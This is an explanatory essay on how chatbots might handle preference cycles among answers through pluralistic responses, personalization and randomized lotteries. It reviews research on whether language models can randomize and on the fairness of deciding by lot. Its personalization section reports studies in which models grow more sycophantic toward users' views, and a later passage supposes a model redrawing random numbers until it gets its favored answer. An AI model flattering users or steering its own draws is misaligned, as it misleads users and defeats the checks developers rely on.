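A chatbot could also give the recommendation, the considerations and the questions together, explaining why a person might want each. Researchers call a response that covers the range of reasonable views "Overton pluralistic". *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes two measures for it. Coverage is the share of the views people hold or find defensible that the response includes. Validity is the share of the response's views that people hold or find defensible. A response that gave two of three such views would have 67% coverage and 100% validity. Adding an invented view would leave coverage unchanged but lower validity to 67%.

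People can also rank the combined response, E. If everyone ranks E second, it beats A by 55 to 45, B by 70 to 30 and C by 75 to 25. E is then the Condorcet winner, so the cycle among A, B and C no longer matters. The same holds whenever everyone has the same second choice and no response is the favorite of a majority.

But if most people find E long and indecisive, it may lose to all three and leave the cycle in place. There is some reason to worry about this, since B also presents both sides and loses to A by 70 to 30. Training may shorten such answers. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models trained to cover several perspectives did so more concisely than untrained models, which gave much longer responses when they had no length limit.

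Someone also has to decide which views count as defensible. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* notes that this decision depends on who proposes the views, who judges them and how the judges' disagreements are handled. Combining answers can therefore move part of the disagreement to this earlier decision.

A list of answers is useful only if someone can choose from it. An agent with access to the user's bank account can give the arguments for and against the loan, but it must still either send the money or not.

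### Personalizing the answer

A chatbot with a record of earlier conversations may not need to ask. If the record shows that a user likes direct recommendations, the chatbot can give A. This works for the same reason as asking and takes less effort from the user, but the inference may be wrong, and the method doesn't help with new users.

The main risk is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) found that profiles built from a user's past conversations were often associated with more agreement. However, the profiles did not increase sycophancy in Llama 4 Scout, possibly because that model was poor at building them. User context also did not increase sycophancy in GPT 5.1. In debates, *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) found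 that even minimal demographic information made models more open to the user's stated opinion, and that richer first-person profiles had a slightly stronger effect.

If this happens on political questions, each user may mostly hear their own views. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* warns that models that frame issues only through a user's worldview could reinforce polarization. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) raises the possibility that personalization could create an echo chamber around each user if it makes models both more persuasive and more easily swayed. These effects could develop over time, but short experiments can't show how large they would be.

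A developer can reduce the risk by personalizing the form of an answer but not its substance. Giving one user a recommendation and another a list of considerations is fairly harmless. It is more worrying if a user who once wrote that families should always help each other hears that lending money to a brother is a good idea, while a more suspicious user hears the opposite about the same brother.

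### When one outcome must apply to everyone

Asking and personalizing work by giving different people different answers, which is impossible when a single decision binds everyone, such as a moderation rule for a shared forum or an action an agent takes on behalf of a group.

Suppose a club of 100 members asks its assistant to book one venue for the annual dinner, and the members rank venues A, B and C as in the 45/30/25 example. If the assistant asks every member, it only gets the same rankings again. Listing the venues with reasons for each might change some minds or uncover a fourth venue that everyone ranks second. If it doesn't, the club still has to choose a venue, and the majority preferences still form a cycle.

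Minimax and Borda would both select A, which 30 members like least, and would select it every year if nobody's preferences changed. The von Neumann winner would give those members a 10% chance of their favorite venue and a 40% chance of their second choice. But half the time it would select B or C, which both lose by much wider margins than A does.

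## Whether deployed language models can carry out a chosen lottery

Suppose the developers of the lending chatbot have decided that it should give A half the time, B a tenth of the time and C the rest. A language model already makes random draws as it writes, but each draw picks a token, whereas the lottery is over whole answers. Currently deployed models are also poor at randomizing, even between two letters.

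### How a model draws a token

At each step, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The software raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum to get the probabilities. It then draws a token using these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again.

Before this conversion, the software divides every score by a number T, called the temperature. This has the same effect as raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results so that they sum to 1. At T = 1, the probabilities do not change. As T approaches 0, the most likely token's probability approaches 100%.

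Another common setting, top-p, excludes unlikely tokens. According to Google Cloud, the software collects tokens from most to least probable until their probabilities add up to p, then draws only from those tokens.

Suppose the first word of the reply determines whether the reply is A, B or C, and the model gives the three words probabilities of exactly 50%, 10% and 40%. At T = 0.5, the software squares these numbers to get 0.25, 0.01 and 0.16, then rescales them to 60%, 2% and 38%. At T = 2, it takes square roots and rescales, which gives 43%, 19% and 38%. Neither result is still a von Neumann winner, because always giving C beats the T = 0.5 lottery by a margin of 0.05, and always giving A beats the T = 2 lottery by 0.04. A top-p of 0.9 removes B, because A and C add up to 90%.

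### A lottery over answers is not a lottery over tokens

A model can reach the same 50/10/40 split by other routes. It might have four equally likely ways to begin C and only one way to begin each of A and B. Or the first word might separate A from the other two, and a later word might distinguish B from C. The table shows the probabilities of A, B and C for each route.

| Where the text splits | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
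|---|---|---|---|
| One word decides | 60 / 2 / 38 | 50 / 10 / 40 | 43 / 19 / 38 |
| C has four possible openings | 83 / 3 / 13 | 50 / 10 / 40 | 31 / 14 / 55 |
| A first, then B or C | 50 / 3 / 47 | 50 / 10 / 40 | 50 / 17 / 33 |

Developers therefore can't predict how changing the temperature will affect the answers unless they know how the model words them. Only a temperature of 1 with no cutoff leaves the lottery's probabilities unchanged.

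Even then, the developers can't look up the probability of A, because it is the sum of the probabilities of every possible text that advises against the loan. To estimate it, they would have to collect many replies to the same prompt, sort them by hand or with another model, and count. With 1,000 replies, the estimate for A would be accurate to about 3 percentage points. A model that reasons before it answers has often settled on an answer by the time it writes the first visible word, so the random draws that decide the answer may occur anywhere in the reasoning.

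### Which settings developers can still change

Developers who build on another company's model may have no control over sampling. According to Anthropic's migration guide, Claude Opus 4.7 and later Opus models return an error if a developer sets temperature, top-p or top-k (a cutoff that keeps a fixed number of tokens) to anything but the default. Anthropic recommends guiding the model through its prompt instead. Claude Haiku 5.5, launched in October, can reject the same settings, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026).

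OpenAI rejects requests to GPT-6 Astra that set a temperature, according to LiteLLM, whose software passes requests on to many companies' models. A comparison by the vendor EvoLink also lists top-p and the option for returning token probabilities as rejected.

Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite accept requests that include these settings but ignore them, according to Schmalbach, a software developer who summarized Google's migration guide. A developer who had used the temperature to tune a lottery would get different proportions of answers without an error message. Google planned for later generations to reject the settings, and Gemini 4 Argon, which Google (2026) made generally available on October 13, presumably does.

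Fixed sampler settings would prevent the distortions in the table if the temperature were 1 and there were no cutoff, but the companies do not disclose all of their settings. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware can still choose the settings.

### Why answers vary at temperature 0

At a temperature of 0, the software takes the most likely token at each step, so the same prompt should produce the same reply every time. But Google Cloud warns that replies can still vary somewhat, and Anthropic tells developers that the setting never guaranteed identical outputs.

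The variation begins with rounding. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. With three significant digits, 1.00 plus 0.004 rounds to 1.00, and adding another 0.004 gives 1.00 again. But if the computer adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and the total rounds to 1.01.

In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, argued that the order of the additions varies mainly because servers handle requests in batches, whose size changes with the number of people using the service. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, quotes this explanation. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) adds that the batch size affects how the software splits up long sums, and therefore the order of the additions. Many people had assumed that the order varied because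 a chip's many cores finish their work at unpredictable times.

A rounding difference can change the output only when two tokens are almost tied. But once one token differs, everything after it can differ too. In the lab's test, 1,000 identical requests produced 80 different outputs, according to Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026). All 1,000 outputs matched after the lab rewrote the routines to add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. SGLang, a program for running language models, now offers this fix, and Morph puts the overhead of full determinism at about 34%.

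This kind of variation can't produce the 50/10/40 lottery. If the word that begins A has a probability of 50% and the word that begins C has 40%, rounding errors are too small to put C ahead, so the chatbot gives A. When two openings are nearly tied, rounding can decide between them, and the advice a user gets may depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment.

### Telling a model to randomize

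Developers could try writing the lottery into the prompt, but GPT-4o did not follow such instructions when Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) tested it in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*. They made 200 separate requests for each set of probabilities, at a temperature of 1. When the prompt asked for two options in the proportion 70 to 30, the model gave the first option every time. With three options at 50, 30 and 20, it gave the first 98% of the time. When the researchers swapped the 70 and the 30, the model switched to the other option, so it was using the numbers in the prompt, but as though it had been asked for the most likely option.

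Raising the temperature would not have fixed this. For some targets, the model's scores for its two leading tokens differed by more than 14, which means odds of over a million to one. A gap of 14 becomes a 70–30 split only at a temperature of about 17. The interface allowed at most 2, which would still leave odds of about 1,100 to 1.

The model also could not produce a random number to work from. Asked for a random integer from 1 to 100, it answered 42 in 78% of replies. Told not to pick 42, it chose 37 in 52% of replies. Walking the model through a sampling procedure step by step did not help because the procedure starts with a random number that the model has to invent.

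Yet the same model could describe the lottery almost perfectly. Jang and colleagues measured errors by the share of probability that would have to move to match the target. The average error was 0.03 when they asked for the probabilities of all the options in a single reply, but at least 0.43 when they asked for one draw per reply, whatever the wording of the prompt.

### Six newer models

GPT-4o dates from 2024, but newer models have the same problem. *Do Language Models Mix?* tested six recent models, three open-weight and three commercial. In the simpler of its two tasks, the model had to choose between two letters, picking one of them with a stated probability. The nine probabilities were 1%, 10%, 25%, 33%, 50%, 67%, 75%, 90% and 99%. The study tested each commercial model 120 times at each probability and each open-weight model 480 times, always in a fresh conversation, and varied the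 letters and their order.

When the probabilities were unequal, the models' reasoning almost always led them to choose the more likely letter. Qwen3.8 and Gemma 4 chose it in all 3,840 of their replies, and Haiku and Gemini in all 960 of theirs. Luna chose the less likely letter in 6 of 960 replies, and Nemotron in 46 of 3,840.

The table gives each model's average error over the nine probabilities, in percentage points. The last column shows the error that a perfect lottery would have by chance in the same number of trials.

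| Model | No randomizer | With randomizer | Perfect lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 16.8 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 18.7 | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.5 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 17.6 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 18.4 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 18.7 | 1.0 | 1.3 |

A model that always chose the likelier letter would have an average error of at least 15.4 points, so the first column is roughly what we would expect from models that hardly randomize.

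Reasoning made the models more deterministic. Qwen3.8's average error was 9.1 points when it had to answer immediately and twice that when it reasoned first. Nemotron chose the less likely letter 1,450 times when answering immediately, but it was favoring whichever letter the instruction named rather than randomizing successfully. When told to choose that letter 1% of the time, it chose it 56% of the time.

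A keyword search of the reasoning suggests that about 65% of Gemma 4's replies included the result of an imagined draw, such as a die roll. Whenever the probabilities were unequal, its final choice was still the more likely letter.

### Replies that compute the mix and then pick one option

The second task was a game in which the model had to work out the right probabilities. Two players, Row and Column, each choose one of two actions without seeing the other's choice. Row does better when the choices match, and Column when they differ. The study raised one of Row's prizes to two, four or eight times the base prize. In equilibrium, Row should still choose each action half the time, because Row's mix has to make both actions equally good for Column, and Column's prizes stay the same.

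In 95 to 99.7% of replies with the prize at its highest, the models playing Row chose the action that could win it. People made the same mistake in an experiment published in 2001, where 96% of them chose that action.

Many of the replies worked out the equilibrium mix correctly and then argued for a single action. In a sample of 68 that the study examined closely, this was true of all 12 replies from Qwen3.8, all 16 from Gemma 4 and 17 of the 20 from Haiku. The other three Haiku replies got the mix wrong or left it unfinished, but also settled on one action. One Gemma 4 reply said that in equilibrium it would be flipping a coin, then continued, "But since I have to pick one". Others justified their choice by saying that the action had the larger probability in the mix.

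The flaw in that reasoning shows only over many replies. If a chatbot reads "A 50%, B 10%, C 40%" and gives A, the lottery allows that answer, but C should also come up in some replies and never does.

### Showing a model its earlier choices

In another version of the letter task, each model made ten decisions in a row and could see its earlier ones. With a target of 50%, five of the six models came within about 5 percentage points, but they did so by switching letters from one decision to the next 80 to 99% of the time. All 48 of Gemma 4's sequences contained exactly five of each letter, while independent coin flips would produce that split in only about 12.

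With unequal probabilities, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8 filled quotas in a similar way, while the other four kept choosing the more likely letter almost every time. A quota produces the right proportions over time, and a developer might accept that. But anyone who could see the record of past answers could often predict the next one, and a chatbot would need a shared record of what it had told other users.

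### What training does to randomness

Language models become worse at randomizing during post-training, which turns a base model trained only to predict text into an assistant. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) compared the base version of Llama 3.1 with four post-trained versions, at 8 and 70 billion parameters. When asked for a random integer from 0 to 10, the base models chose each number fairly equally often. The post-trained models preferred 7, as people do, and Meta's own version chose it most of the time. The larger models did worse on this test than the smaller ones.

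When the models wrote ten random numbers in a row, the post-trained versions usually repeated none, although a truly random sequence of that length most often contains three repeats.

West and Potts also had the models play rock-paper-scissors against a program that was given the probability of each move and played the move that beat the most likely one. A perfectly random player would win as often as it lost. The 70-billion-parameter base model won 34% of rounds and lost 49%, while Meta's post-trained version won 17% and lost 67%.

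In OLMo-2, a model whose developers have released every stage of its training, Jang and colleagues found that the error rose from 0.24 in the base model to 0.32 after training on example answers, 0.41 after DPO and 0.44 after reinforcement learning. Additional training does not by itself increase the error. A version of Qwen2.5 trained further on code, but not on following instructions, had a slightly lower error than the base model (0.17 against 0.20), while the instruction-tuned version had an error of 0.54. The base models were also unreliable. All three that Jang and colleagues compared with their instruction-tuned versions failed on both targets with five unequal options.

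Training can also work in the other direction, as it did in the three-color experiment described earlier. Jang and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, rewarding groups of replies instead of single ones, because rewarding each reply separately makes repeating the best answer the optimal strategy.

### Giving the model a random number

The study with the two letters also gave each model a tool that returned a random number between 0 and 1. The models could call it or not, and could use the result in any way. In the letter task they called it in nearly every decision, and the errors fell to roughly those of a perfect lottery. Almost all choices followed a simple threshold, such as choosing the named letter if the number was below 0.25.

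In the game, models that had the tool did not always use it. Haiku called it almost every time and came close to equilibrium, with an average error of 2.2 points. Gemma 4 called it in 98% of decisions when Row's raised prize was twice the base prize, but in only 7% when the raised prize was higher. Its average error stayed at about 19 points. Four of the six models remained predictable enough that an opponent who had learned their habits could have earned about 4 to 14% more than in equilibrium.

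These results suggest that a model uses a randomizer faithfully when someone else has set the probabilities and nothing in the situation favors one option. Choosing between pieces of advice is less neutral than choosing between two letters, so a chatbot that has learned from RLHF to prefer A might skip the draw, as Gemma 4 did when the prize grew. No one has tested this on real advice, but a cautious developer would not leave the decision to the model.

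### Why varied answers are not evidence of a lottery

Different advice from a chatbot on two days, in response to the same question, does not show that it follows a lottery. The model may have sampled a different first word or processed the question in a larger batch, or the user may have phrased the question differently.

Differences in phrasing can make a population's answers look perfectly mixed. In the version of the game with the smallest prize, Gemma 4 as Row chose whichever action the prompt listed first in all 1,440 replies. Each action came first in half of the prompts, so the totals split exactly 50/50, although the model was not randomizing. Similarly, a chatbot's advice about a brother might split 50/10/40 across all users because they word the question differently, even if each wording always gets the same answer.

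Jang and colleagues used this sensitivity when they had GPT-4o answer 100 opinion-poll questions as simulated respondents. Randomly varying the order of the options, the phrasing and the layout of the prompt brought the combined answers closer to those of real people, reducing the error from 0.46 to 0.36. This method may be good enough for simulating a survey, but it doesn't let developers choose the proportion of each answer.

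Evidence that a model is carrying out a principled lottery would include a target distribution fixed in advance, a reason for its probabilities, and answer frequencies that match it when the same prompt is repeated. Ordinary variation in a model's answers does not provide any of this evidence.

### What a working implementation needs

In the simplest reliable design, ordinary software outside the model makes the draw. The developers first write down the options in enough detail that the model can write any of them on request and a checker can tell them apart. They then calculate the probabilities from measured preferences. When the lending question arrives, the software generates a random number between 0 and 1. It selects A if the number is below 0.50, B if it is from 0.50 up to 0.60, and C otherwise. The software then prompts the model to write the selected answer, and the prompt does not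 mention the others.

When software draws the answer and tells the model which one to give, the model only has to follow a fixed instruction, which models do well. GPT-4o always output the number 5 when told to, but it could not follow a 70–30 instruction. Sampling then affects only the wording, so the temperature no longer changes the lottery. The software should make one draw and record it so that the draw can be checked later. A model that can request another number could in principle keep drawing until it gets the answer it favors, although the models with the randomizer tool rarely requested a second one.

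Setting the probabilities is harder to automate. A developer might ask the model how opinion divides, since models describe distributions much better than they sample from them. But on the 100 poll questions, GPT-4o's descriptions still had an average error of 0.22 against the real results, which could turn A's 50% into 28%. Knowing how many people favor each answer would also not be enough, because the von Neumann winner depends on the pairwise margins.

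Developers also cannot write out options for every question a user might ask. The method of Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang described earlier could partly solve this problem, because it calculates an explicit lottery for each prompt. An ordinary random number generator can then draw an answer from that lottery, but the lottery is only as good as the preference model it is based on.

The draw also controls only the first reply. A user who gets C's questions may write back "just tell me what to do", and the chatbot will probably recommend something. If it usually recommends what A does, many of the conversations that began with C will end with A's advice. The developers therefore have to decide whether the lottery is over first replies or over the advice people end up with, and measure preferences over whichever they choose.

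## Whether choosing an answer by lot is fair

The lending chatbot could follow the 50/10/40 lottery exactly by using a random number generator outside the model. Two users with the same problem could then get different advice, though neither did anything to deserve the difference. People let chance settle some matters, such as which football team kicks off, and philosophers have explained when that is fair. Their explanation supports some lotteries over answers, but gives little support for using the von Neumann winner's probabilities.

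### The argument from equal claims

Bradley and Stefánsson (2023), in *Fairness and risk attitudes*, describe a hospital with one donated kidney and two patients who need it equally, would benefit equally and have waited equally long. Many people think the hospital should draw lots. The total benefit is the same whoever gets the kidney, but after a draw the patient who goes without it has at least had a chance of getting it.

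This judgment conflicts with the economist John Harsanyi's 1955 argument for utilitarianism. Piller explains in *Treating Broome Fairly* that Harsanyi assumed a society should maximize expected utility, as a rational individual does. If giving the kidney to one patient is as good as giving it to the other, a lottery between them is also equally good, since its value is the average of two equal numbers. Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that the lottery is better, because it gives the second patient a "fair shake". An argument from fairness therefore works only if having a chance is valuable in itself.

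The philosopher John Broome proposed allowing for this by including the procedure in the outcome, so that getting the kidney after a fair draw counts as a different outcome from getting it without one. Bradley and Stefánsson also consider whether a 50% chance of a kidney is worth more to a patient than half the value of the kidney. If the chance were worth 60% as much as the kidney, the lottery would give the two patients 1.2 kidneys' worth of value between them, compared with 1 if the hospital chose. They find that few theories of risk support Diamond's judgment without special assumptions. The theory that does best treats chances as things people can care about directly.

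The central rule of Broome's theory in "Fairness" (1990) is to treat equal claims equally. A person has a claim to a good when a reason for giving it to them is also a duty owed to them. Needing something does not always give a person a claim to it. In Piller's example, someone who needs an onion for dinner has no claim on most of the people who could supply one.

By this rule, giving the kidney to neither patient would be perfectly fair. A lottery is less fair, because it equalizes the patients' chances but not their results, and simply handing the kidney to one patient is the least fair. The hospital should still use the kidney, because the benefit outweighs the loss of fairness. If the claims differ in strength, Broome recommends a weighted lottery. *Fairness and the Strengths of Agents' Claims* (Sharadin, 2016) describes this as setting each person's relative chance of winning to the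 relative strength of their claim.

Another defense of lotteries is that they keep bad reasons out of a decision, such as a wish to favor the decider's friends. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Peter Stone holds in *The Luck of the Draw* (2011) that a lottery is appropriate when excluding bad reasons is essential. But a lottery also ignores good reasons, so it is the right method only if the bad reasons it keeps out matter more.

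### Do users have claims to a particular answer?

A kidney can go to only one patient, but a chatbot can give one user a recommendation and ask another user questions. If a user who would prefer answer C gets answer A, nobody else gains. Developers may not know which answer each user wants, but they can reduce that ignorance by asking. Broome's second-best solution, a lottery, is meant for claims that conflict, not for this kind of ignorance.

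It is also unclear who would have the claims. The majority margins come from annotators or survey respondents, most of whom will never read the answer a particular user gets. That user may well have a claim to careful and honest help, but a stranger's wish about what the user should hear is a much weaker basis for a claim.

The argument fits better when a single decision binds a group. The club in the earlier example has 100 members and must book one venue for its annual dinner, so its members' interests do conflict. If they all pay the same dues, it is reasonable to say their claims are equal. The members rank venues A, B and C in the 45/30/25 pattern. The table gives each group's chances of getting its favorite and least favorite venues, in that order.

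| Members | Equal thirds | Random dictatorship | Von Neumann winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 who rank A, B, C | 33% / 33% | 45% / 25% | 50% / 40% |
| 30 who rank B, C, A | 33% / 33% | 30% / 45% | 10% / 50% |
| 25 who rank C, A, B | 33% / 33% | 25% / 30% | 40% / 10% |

Piller notes that Broome's theory leaves open what people have claims to, and which lottery is fair here depends on that. If each member has a claim to their favorite venue, the club should give each venue a third of the probability, since no other lottery gives everyone the same chance. If each member instead has a claim to an equal say, random dictatorship is the natural choice, because it gives every member a 1% chance of deciding for the club.

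The von Neumann winner satisfies neither version. B has more first-choice supporters than C but gets a quarter of C's probability. C gets 1.6 percentage points for each member who ranks it first and B gets 0.33, nearly a fivefold difference between people whose claims are supposed to be equal. The probabilities are calculated from the margins between venues, which don't measure the strength of anyone's claim.

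A choice between two options shows the mismatch more clearly. In "Should the Numbers Count?" (1977), John Taurek considered whether to rescue five people or one other person when it is impossible to save all six. He was inclined to toss a coin, which would give each of the six the same chance of survival. In *Kamm on fairness* (1998), Broome argues that tossing a coin is the only fair procedure, but that saving five lives is enough of a benefit to override fairness.

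Suppose a rescuer can save either one person or five others. If all six vote for their own rescue, the von Neumann winner is to save the five with certainty. It is random only when majorities form a cycle (or tie exactly), whereas equal claims can conflict whenever people want different things. Someone who wants lotteries because people have equal claims should therefore want them in many cases where the von Neumann winner is not random, and would choose different probabilities in the cases where it is.

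### Is random dictatorship fairer?

Random dictatorship and the von Neumann winner both pass two basic tests of fairness described in *Incentives in Social Decision Schemes with Pairwise Comparison Preferences* (Brandt, Lederer and Suksompong, 2022). Anonymity requires a rule to treat all voters alike, and neutrality requires it to treat all options alike.

Random dictatorship has the advantage that nobody can gain by lying about their preferences. Allan Gibbard's work from 1977 implies that it is the only anonymous rule that gives every option some way of winning and prevents such gains however much people value each option. The von Neumann winner does not prevent them. If the 30 members who rank B first all pretended to prefer C, C would be the reported favorite of 55 members and would win outright. Those 30 would get their second choice for certain instead of facing a 50% chance of their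 last. A club that used the von Neumann winner might therefore favor whichever members were best organized.

The main objection to random dictatorship is that it can overrule a large majority. If 99 of the 100 members rank the same venue first, it still has a 1% chance of booking the remaining member's favorite. A chatbot that applied it to a million conversations with this split would give about 10,000 people an answer that almost nobody ranks first. Derek Parfit argued similarly, in reply to Taurek, that the larger number should prevail precisely because each person counts equally.

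This reply is weaker when there is a cycle, because every venue then has a majority against it. It is also less clear what a majority would choose if the members voted on the procedure itself. Suppose each member prefers whichever procedure is more likely to give them the better venue:

- 75 members prefer random dictatorship to the von Neumann winner. A's supporters accept a slightly lower chance of their favorite because their risk of getting their last choice falls from 40% to 25%, and B's supporters do better on both counts.
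- 70 members prefer always booking A to random dictatorship.
- 55 members prefer the von Neumann winner to always booking A.

So the votes on procedures also form a cycle. The von Neumann winner loses one of these votes even though its expected margin over random dictatorship is zero. The expected margin includes how much more often each person gets a better venue, and each of C's 25 supporters gains much more from the von Neumann winner than each of the others loses. A simple vote ignores the size of these gains and losses.

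Random dictatorship is therefore fairer if fairness means an equal say. A developer who appeals to equal claims should prefer it, or a lottery that gives each of the three answers a one-third chance. The case for the von Neumann winner has to rest on extending majority rule to situations where no answer has a majority over every other.

### What people accept

Even when people think two claims are equal, they often refuse to let chance decide between them. Keren and Teigen (2010), in *Decisions by coin toss*, told Dutch students about a road accident that left a 69-year-old woman and a 32-year-old man in need of the only intensive care place. The young man had caused the accident, but he had longer to live. Of the students who judged the arguments, 59% thought both sides were equally strong, but only 17% of those who had to choose what to do chose a coin toss.

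In a similar test, the students had to allocate a kidney. About 53% thought the arguments were equal, but only 26% chose a coin toss. This gap disappeared when little was at stake. When two friends could not decide between a play and a concert, 42% thought the arguments were equal and 52% accepted a coin toss.

The wording also mattered a great deal. In one version of the accident story, 30% chose to "toss a coin", 67% chose to use "a random device", and 78% chose to give both victims "an equal chance", though all three phrases describe much the same procedure. A developer would probably find more support by asking users whether the chatbot should give every reasonable answer a chance than by asking whether a random number should decide what it tells them. The second question is closer to what users would experience.

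Acceptance rose when chance protected people from bias. Students rated a coin toss for the kidney at 3.7 on a scale from 0 to 10, but at 5.5 if the doctor was related to one of the patients, which fits Stone's account. Emphasizing that the doctors were deadlocked also raised support for a coin in the accident story, from 23% to 48%. A developer might therefore win some people over by explaining the cycle.

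However, Keren and Teigen mention an unpublished experiment in which a doctor found no reason to prefer either of two treatments for a cancer patient, so tossed a coin. People strongly disliked this too, although no second patient was competing for anything. A user asking for advice is more like that cancer patient than like the two people who need a kidney, and may expect a reason for the answer even when the reasons for each option are equally strong.

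Courts and the public have reacted similarly outside the laboratory. A New York judge was censured for tossing a coin to choose between jail sentences of 20 and 30 days. In a Swiss survey that Keren and Teigen cite, only 26% of people found a lottery acceptable for choosing the site of a nuclear waste facility. Lotteries for school places in Brighton and Hove, England, caused a public outcry, though *The equality of lotteries* (Saunders, 2008) defends them.

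None of these studies involved a preference cycle or a chatbot. Most participants in the experiments were students making hypothetical choices between two options. People may care less about how a chatbot chooses between two reasonable ways of answering than about who gets an intensive care place. They might also object more to a random answer if they expected the chatbot to know the right one.

### How much randomness, and how often

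*Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* gives two factors that affect whether people will accept a lottery. One is the amount of randomness, which favors the von Neumann winner over random dictatorship.

The other factor is voters' aversion to risk, which matters more if the decision is rarely repeated. Choosing the US president by lottery would be highly controversial. A small group that often votes on where to hold its next meeting might find a lottery acceptable or even desirable, because good and bad luck tend to even out.

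How quickly the outcomes even out depends on the probabilities. The club's 30 supporters of B have a 10% chance of getting their favorite venue each year, so the chance that they never get it in ten years is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If coworkers used the same lottery to choose a lunch place on 250 working days, B would usually come up between 16 and 34 times.

A popular chatbot may answer thousands of users a month who ask whether to lend money to a brother, but the decision is repeated only for the developer. A user who asks once gets one draw and has no later draws to make up for a bad one. The case for a lottery is stronger for questions that the same person asks often, such as what to cook or which song to play next.

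When a group faces the same decision repeatedly, it may not need chance. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* points out that the probabilities can also represent shares of time or money. A club that held ten dinners could have five at venue A, one at B and four at C, and could still draw lots for the order. Every member would then get exactly the proportions that the lottery provides only on average.

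### Randomizing the allocation of scarce goods

The argument from equal claims is stronger when an AI system decides who gets a job interview or a loan. In *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022), Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argue that one employer's arbitrary decision may not be a serious wrong, but it becomes one when many employers use the same system and it rejects the same people everywhere. They suggest randomness as a possible remedy. Suppose ten employers share a system that always rejects a certain applicant. If each employer instead gave that applicant an independent 30% chance of an interview, the applicant would have about a 97% chance of getting at least one.

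Shomik Jain, Creel and Ashia Wilson extended this argument in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely on Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (2024), drawing on Broome's idea of claims. Because a predictive score is uncertain, the applicant with the slightly higher score may not have the stronger claim. Always picking the higher score gives the other applicant nothing, while a weighted lottery gives some recognition to both claims.

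Randomizing can also reduce inequality between groups. *First-See-Then-Design* (Gupta, Kalampalikis and colleagues, 2026) compared lending policies on a German credit dataset. A lender that cares only about its own expected return does best by approving everyone whose predicted chance of repaying is above a cutoff. But when Gupta and colleagues measured fairness by the differences between groups' expected benefits, randomized policies produced less inequality than fixed cutoffs for the same benefit to the lender.

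Suppose a lender has two cutoff rules. One leaves men 10 points better off than women on average, and the other does the reverse. If the lender picks a rule at random for each applicant, the expected gap is zero. If it picks one rule at random for everyone, each group has the same prospects beforehand, but one still ends up 10 points behind.

These arguments apply to a chatbot when it distributes something limited, for example by recommending one of several equally good plumbers to everyone in a town. If it always named the same plumber, the others would lose work to which they have an equal claim. In the lending question, the user decides about the brother's loan and the chatbot only gives advice, so it isn't distributing anything limited.

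### Which answers may enter the lottery

Each user gets only the answer drawn for them, however well balanced the lottery is. So a developer should include an answer in the lottery only if it would be acceptable to give it every time. Stone's criterion also requires that the draw not ignore any good reason for choosing one included answer over another. The developer can't use popularity in place of either condition, because people may prefer an answer that is false or that harms someone else.

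If a user asks the chatbot for its favorite color, red, blue and green are all acceptable answers. The question has no correct answer, nobody is worse off for hearing "green", and the experiments suggest that people accept chance when little is at stake. A lottery is harmless here, but fairness does not require one because nobody has a claim to a particular color.

Choosing by lot needs more care when a user asks a contested political question, such as whether a city should cap rents. One accurate answer might emphasize the benefits to current tenants, another the effect on the supply of housing, and a third the rights of owners. If the chatbot drew one of these at random, its answers would be balanced across all users, but each user would read only one side. It would be better to include all three and randomize their order, because a developer who chose the order could be favoring a side.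 The six possible orders should be equally likely, since weighting them by majority margins would let public opinion influence a draw that is meant to be neutral.

A chatbot should not choose by lot between true and false medical claims. Antibiotics do not cure colds, even if people's preferences over "yes", "no" and "it depends" form a cycle. A lottery that chose "yes" 10% of the time would ignore the evidence, which is a good reason to answer "no", and would mislead about 100,000 of every million people who asked. When the evidence is uncertain, the chatbot should state the uncertainty. Telling every user that a treatment works for about 70% of patients is far more useful than telling 70% of users that it works and the rest that it doesn't. A draw could still choose between accurate explanations, such as a short one and a detailed one.

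The last case is a request that some people think the chatbot should refuse, such as instructions for opening a lock without a key. Suppose the chatbot uses a lottery to give full instructions 10% of the time and otherwise declines or suggests a locksmith. If each request triggers a new draw, someone who asks ten times has a 65% chance of getting the instructions, and someone who asks 22 times has a 90% chance. The lottery would mostly deny the instructions to people who don't persist, including those locked out of their own homes.

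Drawing once per user would prevent this unless the user opened a second account, but it would not make the decision fair. If the instructions are too dangerous to give, possible victims have reason to object whenever the lottery allows an answer. If the instructions are safe enough to give, users who lose the draw are refused help for no good reason. The developer should use a fixed rule to decide whether to help, and could then use a lottery to choose between acceptable ways of helping or declining.

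Deciding which answers to admit can matter more than the lottery. In the 45/30/25 example, excluding C makes A the winner, excluding A makes B the winner, and excluding B makes C the winner. A developer who knows the margins could therefore make any answer win by finding a reason to exclude the one that beats it. To prevent this, developers should set the conditions for admission before measuring people's preferences, and apply the same conditions to every answer.

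## Whether a randomized policy can be consistent

Even if every answer in the lottery is acceptable, a user who asks twice whether to lend money to a brother may first get a recommendation to refuse and then a set of questions. Most people would call that inconsistent, but the word can refer to several complaints, and only some of them apply to a lottery.

### Four kinds of consistency

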